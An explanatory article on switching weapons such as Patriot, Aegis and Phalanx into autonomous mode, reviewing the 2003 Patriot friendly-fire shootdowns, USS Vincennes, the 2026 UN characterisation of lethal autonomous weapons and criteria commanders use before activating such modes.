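# Switching weapons into autonomous mode: operator training, monitoring and the commander's responsibility

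## What an autonomous mode is and who controls it

An autonomous mode is a setting in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by its operator. Armed forces have had weapons with this setting for about half a century, mostly guns and missiles that protect a ship or base from attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one at a time. More recently, makers have added it to drones that recognise targets with machine learning. A person still turns the mode on, but then monitors the weapon's choice of targets instead of choosing them. With some weapons, the operator has nothing more to do once the mode is on.

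The definition depends only on what the weapon does after a human activates it. The Turkish broadcaster A News, in an explainer on the UN arms talks of November 2026, said that once activated, the system picks a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The user may therefore not know which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* that even an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in a sense, because it explodes under whoever steps on it. A drone with advanced software falls outside the definition if a remote pilot makes every decision about targets and force.

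### One weapon, several settings

Many weapons are autonomous only some of the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group that wants Congress to legislate on the subject, cites the Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx defence systems as long-serving weapons that can, under defined conditions, attack without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. Whether they operate this way depends on the mode they are set to.

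Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. It consists of a radar, launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches "tracks", the objects that the radar is following. Public accounts describe two main settings. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies and ranks the tracks, and an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer starts the attack on any track that fits its rules, and the operator can only veto it. Strictly speaking, Patriot hardly has a fully manual mode, because the operator relies on the computer's classification in both settings. That reliance was a factor in 2003, when Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft.

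Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) lists four settings for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system. In manual, a sailor has to engage each track directly. In semi-auto, the system works out how to hit the track and a person makes the final decision. "Auto SM" automates more of the work, but a sailor must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Aegis fires by itself only in "auto-special", at whatever meets parameters the crew wrote beforehand, and the sailors can still stop it.

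Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against a missile seconds away. In its automatic setting, it searches for targets, judges whether each one is a threat, tracks it and fires. In its manual setting against aircraft and missiles, it does everything except fire, then signals the operator to do so. "Manual" on Phalanx therefore means roughly what "semi-automatic" means on Patriot, so comparing the two systems by their labels gives the wrong idea of the human's role.

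These systems have caused comparatively little legal argument. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) attributes this to two things: the weapons are programmed to work within strict parameters that they cannot change, and they usually target incoming ordnance. The second reason is weaker for Patriot and Aegis, which can also fire at crewed aircraft.

Bullfrog, a new weapon, shows the labelling problem. It is a robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun at drones, and the US Marine Corps chose it in July 2026 for an air defence unit that rides on two light vehicles. The maker, Allen Control Systems, sells it as an "autonomous weapon system". It detects and tracks a drone and then aims the gun automatically, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). But according to TechSpot's *The Marines'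 new AI gun can track and target people*, Bullfrog presents the target to an operator, who must give the command to fire. The company told the press that "robust software protections" prevent the system from engaging targets fully autonomously, including people, whom it can also identify and track.

None of these three accounts describes a setting in which Bullfrog fires without approval, so on the public evidence it is a semi-automatic weapon that is labelled autonomous. The company's wording suggests that software prevents it from firing without approval, and the maker can presumably rewrite that software. A buyer would want to know who is allowed to change it.

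A loitering munition flies over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in striking it. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radar transmissions and dives onto the source. Launching the Harpy activates it, and it has no automatic setting that a crew can switch on and off during a watch. The same manufacturer's later Harop carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose the target and break off the attack. The two aircraft do much the same job, but they differ in who controls them, mainly because of the data link.

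### Operator and commander

The operator and the commander both have control over an autonomous mode. The operator runs the weapon and can change its mode. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that the US military's directive on autonomous weapons defines the operator as a person, so a person must make any judgement that the directive reserves to the operator. The commander has the authority to order or permit the autonomous mode and to limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

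The authority to use an autonomous mode and the job of operating it often belong to different people. An air defence crew fires under a standing order from a higher headquarters, called the weapon control status, which sets how freely the crew may shoot. On a warship, the captain holds the authority and sailors operate the system from consoles. With a small drone, one soldier may do both jobs.

The operator and the commander also know different things. The operator sees the screen and may notice a track behaving oddly. The commander is more likely to know where friendly aircraft are flying, or that refugees have started to use a road. Each needs the other's information to judge an attack well. In an autonomous mode, the weapon fires without a pause for them to confer, so they have to share what they know beforehand.

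### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon waits for that person's approval before each attack, as in Patriot's semi-automatic setting. In an autonomous mode, the person is either *on the loop* or *out of the loop*. A person on the loop watches the weapon attack by itself and can stop it, as with Patriot in automatic or Aegis in auto-special. With a person out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, as with Harpy.

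Terms such as "on the loop" describe where a person sits in the process, but not whether they can do anything useful from there. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that on-the-loop oversight "collapses" in realistic conditions, because the machine outpaces human thought and operators tend to go along with its output (automation bias). The group proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. That exemption is substantial, because ship and missile defence is where crews have supervised automatic fire for decades and where they have the least time to decide.

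An operator in the loop can also have little real control. Bullfrog's operator can still prevent a shot by refusing to press the button, so TechSpot overstates the problem when it says the final press "means little" when software has found, followed and recommended the target. But an operator who sees the target only through the weapon's own sensors and software may have little basis for refusing.

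It is also unclear which decision counts as control. A commander who spends a day working out what Aegis may shoot at in auto-special takes no part in the shot itself, but has shaped it more than the sailor who watches the console. Arab News reports the official wording used by the United States ("appropriate levels of human judgment") and France ("appropriate control" by a commander). Both allow for control exercised before the shot.

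### From planning to expiry

People can do different things at each stage of using an autonomous mode. In planning, the commander sets limits. Activation starts the mode. During supervision, someone watches the weapon. An engagement is one attack on one target. The process ends with disengagement, when a person takes the weapon out of the mode or stops an attack, or with expiry, when the weapon reaches its time limit, runs out of fuel or destroys itself.

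| Stage | Air defence system with a crew | Loitering munition without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The commander decides what the system may attack, where and for how long | The commander also fixes the search area and the target's features before launch |
| Activation | An operator switches the mode on | The crew launches the munition |
| Supervision | The operator watches the tracks and can change the mode | None |
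| Engagement | The system fires unless the operator stops it | The munition dives onto a target that it has found |
| End | The operator switches the mode off | The munition strikes, or runs out of fuel |

After a single activation, a weapon may fire many times or never. A ship can spend hours in an autonomous mode with an empty sky and then fire repeatedly within a minute. The person who activates the mode is in effect approving attacks on objects that nobody has yet seen, and the longer the mode stays on, the older that approval is when an attack happens.

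The operator of a crewed system can still change their mind after activating autonomous mode. They can't recall a burst that Phalanx has already fired, but they may be able to stop the next one. If a munition has no communications link, nobody can call it off after launch.

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), a Help Net Security opinion piece that relays reporting by *The New York Times*, says that the drone had no parts for remote piloting. Its operators reportedly programmed it to fly to the area, and software on board chose what to strike. This account is second-hand and relies on what Ukrainian investigators and other experts concluded from wreckage, so it may not be fully reliable. If it is right, nobody could have called the drone off after launch.

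Militaries have a serious reason to build weapons that can operate autonomously: an enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, but adds that unintended attacks are also most dangerous when the link is jammed, because no human can intervene.

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, apply to the use of autonomous modes. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require the people who plan and carry out an attack to verify targets, limit civilian harm and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The duty to cancel is hard to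 meet with a weapon that nobody can recall.

### The UN characterisation of September 2026

States have argued for more than a decade over which weapons count as autonomous. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 characterises a "lethal autonomous weapon system" as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" (wording set out in Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The system must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target without intervention by its operator, and the attack must be of a kind that "results in loss of life".

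This is close to the plain definition above, but it covers what a system *can* do, whereas an autonomous mode is something a crew turns on. According to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript of the last day, the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to qualify even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. Bullfrog is harder to place because one can argue either way about whether a gun is "capable" of firing by itself if only a software lock prevents it.

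Sari's own doubts are about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts said "functionally integrated" components, which limited the category to parts that the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari thinks it may be looser. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, the "system" could change from one attack to the next, and equipment that is not a weapon might need a legal review as part of a weapon.

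The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a debate on 31 August about whether the definition should include lethality. The United States wanted it included. France said that humanitarian law has no concept of lethality, and supported a text that also covered systems that injure people or damage objects. The adopted sentence mentions loss of life, but the Chair said that delegates must read it together with a sub-paragraph on effects. In the draft, that sub-paragraph kept a lethal system in the category even when someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects.

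The exclusion clause matters most for commanders. Under the draft that delegates debated, a system falls outside the category when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Some older weapons show why states wanted this exclusion. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes a US Army missile design that would release six submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. People would choose the group, and each submunition would then select a vehicle within it.

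Ireland called the clause a loophole. Its delegate argued, according to the afternoon's United Nations transcript, that the operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. Bangladesh objected that a "specific group" might be a broad class of targets, from which the machine would make the actual selection. The Chair answered Bangladesh's objection on the last day, saying the phrase means a group that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system stays in the category.

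By that test, the submunitions fall outside the category when people have picked out one column of tanks, while a Harpy sent to find any radar of a given type falls inside it. But the Chair's explanation leaves out elapsed time, which was Ireland's point. A column that an officer identified ten minutes ago is probably still the same column, but after several hours the vehicles on that stretch of road may belong to someone else.

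## What went wrong with Patriot in 2003 and aboard USS Vincennes

US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Both times, the crew's screen showed an incoming enemy missile. The Army had brought Patriot to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews were allowed to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crew in the first shootdown used that permission.

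Much of what the public knows about these events comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The Army asked his team to explain the shootdowns. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the eleven engagements by US units, or 18 percent, were friendly fire.

### The British Tornado

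At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair, and its pilot had just begun to descend. The British board of inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. Patriot's computer compares the way an object flies with stored criteria, and the crew sees the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the icon showed one coming straight at the battery.

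The crew made one check, an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which is a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted kind, which all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a Tornado whose IFF had no power would presumably have answered neither kind.

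The board says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. Neither explains how they measured the time, and the two figures may cover different parts of the sequence. The crew fired within the self-defence rules, but the board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Someone at headquarters might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery could barely contact them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace.

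The board calls this situation "autonomous" operation and lists it as a contributory factor. The word here means that the battery was working on its own, not that it was in an autonomous mode. The board's published summary doesn't give the mode. Its statement that the crew "launched the missile" suggests that a person ordered the shot, but the Defense Science Board describes the way crews ran Patriot in Iraq as "largely automatic". So the public record doesn't settle whether an operator ordered the shot at the Tornado or the computer fired because nobody vetoed it. In either mode, the crew would have been relying on the same icon.

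The same ambiguity affects a 2003 Army lessons-learned briefing, which advised that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) took this as advice to keep Patriot out of automatic mode. If "autonomous" is read as the British board used it, the advice would be for batteries to stay in contact with headquarters.

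### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive reported that the battery's crew had left it on automatic while they took cover, and that it had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If that is right, the crew was not supervising the battery at the time, although Patriot is an operator-supervised weapon.

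Commanders had by then become wary of automatic fire. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how, after the Tornado shootdown, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could still pick a target, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot. But readying a launcher, normally a preparatory step, would now release a missile if the system already had a target.

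Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq, near Karbala. US intelligence had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads. The standing order was "weapons free", the most permissive weapon control status. Riggs (2004) explains in *Blue On Blue* that this status allows a battalion to launch without approval from higher command.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported what happened next, based on a summary released by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front did the same and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at it. As the reports came in, the operators became "increasingly confident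 that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

Unnamed Army sources told Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, that the symbol on the screens looked unlike any false track the crews had seen before. They said the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery, the unit that fired.

The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

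According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's sources support Hawley, describing an order that "cocked the gun" and led to an automated launch. The difference matters a good deal because it concerns whether people decided to fire or the mode turned an order to get ready into an attack. The disagreement may be impossible to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

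Hawley also doubts that the crew knowingly engaged an aircraft. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars rather than a real object. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. On his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found White's jet instead. Ding describes how such "ghost tracks" could arise when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If so, the agreement between batteries was poor confirmation of the track, because their radars may have created it together.

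The crew could have tested the symbol by calling up further data on the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. Riggs's sources say the missiles were already leaving the launchers before anyone had checked. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen then showed White's lead aircraft as a ballistic missile too. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, waited to examine the flight data, and held fire.

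The Army already had evidence that the screens could be wrong. Before the invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the units in Kuwait. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him that they had nearly shot down an F-18.

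### What the inquiries concluded

The British board found no single cause for the loss of the Tornado. Besides the missing IFF reply, it blamed Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which the programmers had based on the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. Ivor Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, singled out these points.

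The board's longer list includes flight routes that took no account of where the batteries were, and the training of Patriot crews. Crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They practised on generic threats and got little training in recognising false alarms.

Central Command reached a narrower conclusion about the Tornado. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and was not negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). This is compatible with the British findings, because a crew can follow the rules and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the rules allow it to treat the computer's label as proof.

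The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. It named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq were working with many friendly aircraft overhead. The panel wanted operators to have more control over a battery's actions.

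Hawley's team began with a question from Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, who wanted to know how to produce vigilance at the right moment in work that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley recalls in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that Vane was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Later writers often quote these two phrases, which express the concerns that prompted the study rather than its findings.

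The team traced the failures back to what it called "undisciplined automation" in Patriot's design. The designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without finding out whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers didn't fully fix the problem in later software, and crew training didn't include warnings about it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its board of inquiry criticised their training as "rote drills". Hawley argues that by 2003 these decisions had made crews prone to automation bias.

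Vane's phrase about trust fits the evidence better than the one about vigilance. Vigilance in the strict sense means noticing a rare event during a long watch, and both crews noticed the track at once. The crew that shot down the Tornado even queried it. But neither crew questioned the classification behind the symbol, and their training gave them little reason to. Telling them to watch the screen more closely would not have helped unless they were also told to doubt what they saw there.

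The Army changed the system afterwards. Some units had kept their launchers on standby as a makeshift safeguard, and a new feature called Weapon Safe replaced this practice. Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, but the operator still has to judge the track correctly.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, but its crew decided to fire, having mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Human-factors specialists had discussed the case widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot.

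They also had better information than the Patriot crews did. According to Ding, the official investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. Four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, several times longer than the British board's estimate for the Tornado. The crew had been investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant vessels, so they already had reason to expect hostility.

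The Navy and Congress explained the misreading as "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Aegis showed altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Someone may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for falling altitude.

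Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction suggests another explanation, that Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received correct figures for the wrong aircraft, which really was descending. If Dotterway is right, "misreading correct data" is a little unfair to the crew, because the system had reassigned the number without alerting them.

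On any of these accounts, keeping the autonomous mode off didn't protect the airliner. An operator's approval helps only if the operator understands the target correctly, and the crew of the Vincennes misjudged it despite accurate data. Still, we can't conclude that Aegis would have done better alone, because nothing in the record shows how it would have responded to Flight 655 under whatever parameters the crew might have written for auto-special.

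### Was the cause in the design?

Ding argues that the decisive errors in both cases came years before the shootdowns, in the way the US military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, the military and its contractor settle the requirements first, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators give most of their feedback near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

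Aegis is his strongest example. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its developer, RCA, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. Jaffe remembers the Navy's review of the software requirements as a single meeting of a few hours. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, also criticised the testing of Aegis, in which crews could often deduce roughly when a simulated threat would come and from which direction. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight can't have shaped the answers. The 153-page Fogarty report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

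The origin of Patriot's automatic mode also supports Ding. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic had been adapted from Safeguard, a US anti-missile system built for nuclear war. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where objects are much easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. The Army first told crews not to use it. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against ballistic missiles that came too fast for people to handle step by step.

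Design explains some of the British board's findings well, especially the overly broad missile criteria, but better software development wouldn't have repaired the Tornado's IFF, delivered the battery's communications equipment or moved the flight route. Design and human decisions both contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Commanders improvised the standby procedure because Patriot had no proper setting for what they wanted, and the tactical director misjudged what his order would do.

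Ding says that boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design process because the military operators who staff them don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. This describes the Fogarty report better than the Patriot inquiries. The British board listed the missile criteria first among its factors, and the Defense Science Board criticised the software and displays. Hawley also traces the crews' errors to designers and testers, but he includes trainers and unit commanders. Ding relies on Hawley for much of his Patriot case, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings.

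Ding also lacks a good comparison. He compares three accidents involving systems that the military bought in the traditional way with one success, a tool for scheduling flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul that engineers developed in close contact with its users. This success shows that quick feedback can fix software under pressure, but not that weapons developed this way shoot down fewer friendly aircraft.

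Ding concedes that the ghost tracks were relatively unpredictable and would have been hard to find during development. The false tracks in Jordan and Kuwait suggest that the fault was known by April 2003, even if nobody could yet explain it. Developers might have missed the problem without being negligent, but the Army still had time to warn every crew about it.

Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, since they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. That is plausible for the Tornado, but Alpha Battery's officers checked the flight data and spared the other F/A-18, which is evidence against it as a general rule. The next day, according to Riggs's sources, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was cut off from its command centre. Echo's officers had the authority to fire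 but didn't, because they no longer trusted the system.

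## Deciding to switch the autonomous mode on

Hawley, who spent decades studying how Patriot's automatic mode goes wrong, does not oppose its use. He writes that in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who approve every shot "could be overwhelmed". A crew that trusts the automation too little can then fail as badly as one that trusts it too much. His early studies weighed against using automatic mode for ordinary aircraft, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous cases poorly. A commander therefore needs criteria for telling these situations apart.

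Seven criteria come up in military doctrine, policy and research:

- People have too little time to make the decisions themselves.
- The system can identify its targets reliably.
- Few friendly or civilian objects are present.
- The commander has limited the area and the duration.
- Conditions are inside the operating envelope, meaning those for which the military tested and approved the weapon.
- Someone can stop the weapon.
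- The person giving the order has the authority to give it.

Lack of time is the reason to switch the mode on. The other six limit the harm it can do.

### How much time is too little

Suppose a warship's radar is 20 metres above the water and an anti-ship missile approaches 5 metres above the sea. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. A standard approximation gives the distance in kilometres at which the radar can first see it, with both heights in metres:

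$$4.12 \times (\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{5}) \approx 27.6$$

At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers those 28 km or so in about 92 seconds.

Suppose that an operator needs 20 seconds to examine each track and decide whether to fire. One missile leaves time to spare, but six arriving together need 120 seconds. The operator finishes the fourth decision after 80 seconds, when the missiles are 3.6 km away, and they hit eight seconds before the operator would finish the fifth. The real margin is smaller, because the ship's own missiles also need time to reach their targets. These numbers are illustrative, but in general people run out of time when the number of threats multiplied by the time each one needs exceeds the warning time.

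Adding operators can also help. If two operators split the six missiles, each needs 60 seconds. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence lets a unit divide control of its weapons among several positions, by type of threat or by sector. Earlier warning helps even more. An aircraft 3,000 metres up would have a line of sight to the same missile from about 235 km, or 13 minutes of flight, if its radar were powerful enough. So it's worth asking whether more operators or better sensors would solve the problem before switching the weapon to autonomous mode.

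The shortage of time also limits what a supervisor can do after switching the mode on. An operator who needs 20 seconds per track can still examine only four of the six. If the operator is in the loop, so that the weapon needs their approval to fire, any missiles among the other two get through. With the operator on the loop, the system doesn't wait for approval and can shoot at a track it has misidentified before the operator examines it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) includes both arrangements in its model of how people and automation share decisions.

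### Identification and the number of friendly aircraft

The U.S. Army describes two ways of identifying an object in the air. Positive identification uses the object's own characteristics, such as its appearance, its electronic emissions or its answer to an IFF query. Procedural identification uses agreed rules about where, when and how high friendly aircraft fly. Units generally combine the two methods. Ballistic missiles have a distinctive flight path, so the Army advises basing the rules for attacking them on trajectory. Aircraft are harder to identify, partly because both sides may fly the same type.

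This makes an autonomous mode easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against aircraft. But restricting the mode to ballistic missiles protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode under this restriction, and the pilot was still killed.

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when enemy objects are rare. In the 30 days of the 2003 war that it examined, the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose that the system classifies each sortie once, detects every missile and mistakes 0.1 percent of the sorties for missiles:

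- False alarms: 41,000 × 0.001 = 41
- Real alarms: 9
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18 percent

The system would be right about 99.9 percent of friendly sorties, yet more than four in five of its alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to misread no more than about one sortie in 4,600. (This 18 percent has no connection with Hawley's figure for the share of US Patriot engagements that were friendly fire, which happens to be the same number.)

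The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and Patriot's record in 2003 was far better than the example. Its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But the example's other assumptions make the system look safer than it is. About 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, many of them could observe the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a tiny chance of error in each can lead to a shootdown.

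Patriot also didn't detect or stop everything. According to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, thought Patriot couldn't handle low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles. The figure of nine leaves out missiles that Patriot didn't engage. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that Samson found 23 Iraqi missile launches in an Army report. Replacing nine with 23 raises the share of real alarms to only 36 percent.

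A commander can change these odds without changing the software, by choosing when and where to switch the autonomous mode on. The 41,000 sorties were spread over a month and a whole theatre of war, but an autonomous mode might run for one hour over one base. If ten missiles arrive in that hour and the radar detects only 100 friendly flights, the same error rate gives an expected 0.1 false alarms, and 99 percent of alarms are real. The number of friendly and civilian objects should therefore be a separate criterion for switching the mode on.

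Commanders can reduce that number by routing aircraft away from the battery. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this purpose. According to *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. A warship far out at sea might meet that condition, but a battery next to a city with a working airport would not.

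The sky may be crowded when a crew most needs autonomous mode. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to require Patriot to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, so a commander might be unable to clear the airspace. A second check on each alarm would help. If it rejected nine in ten false alarms and kept all the real ones, the share of alarms that were real in the 2003 example would rise from 18 to 69 percent. But the check has to use different evidence, because a second radar that suffers from the same interference adds little.

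### Limits on area, time and conditions

Limits on area and duration keep the real situation close to what the commander expected when activating the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires US weapons to stay within such limits or, if they cannot, to stop or ask the operator. The text under negotiation at the United Nations in March 2026 would also confine a system to "a defined perimeter", according to Persi Paoli and colleagues.

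Duration also matters because the risk to friendly aircraft builds up for as long as the mode is on. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft an hour pass through the defended area, and the system has a 0.2 percent chance of wrongly attacking each one. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 0.4 an hour, or 0.1 over a 15-minute raid and 3.2 over an eight-hour watch. Since the mode stops missiles only while they are arriving, leaving it on between raids to save the crew the trouble of switching adds danger and gains nothing, unless the next raid comes too fast for the crew to react.

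In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Cherry and Johnson, both officers and military lawyers, compare an autonomous system to a platoon of US Marines. A platoon decides for itself how to carry out its commander's intent, within the rules of engagement and other orders. An autonomous system similarly works within preset parameters, which may include geographic restrictions. The comparison helps explain how a commander can control a system without directing each action. It's weaker once the situation changes, because Marines can realise that an order no longer makes sense, while a weapon may keep applying its parameters.

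The operating envelope matters because error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Legal approval also depends on the setting, because a state's review of a new weapon, as Cherry and Johnson explain, examines its main purpose or the range of circumstances for which it was designed. A commander who uses the weapon outside that range can no longer rely on the test results or the legal review.

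It can be hard to tell where the tested envelope ends. A Patriot battery facing ballistic missiles in 2003 was doing the job for which the Army had upgraded it, but there were an unusual number of other Patriot radars nearby, which may have produced the false tracks. So a commander needs to know which targets and surroundings the testers used.

### Stopping the weapon and authorising its use

All of these judgements come before the attack, and some will turn out to be wrong, which is why there must be a working way to stop it. US Army doctrine provides several orders with different effects. "Engage hold" stops a system in automatic mode from attacking one specified target. It applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, which defends against longer-range ballistic missiles. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency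 order to stop firing, and also requires crews to prevent missiles in flight from hitting, if technically possible.

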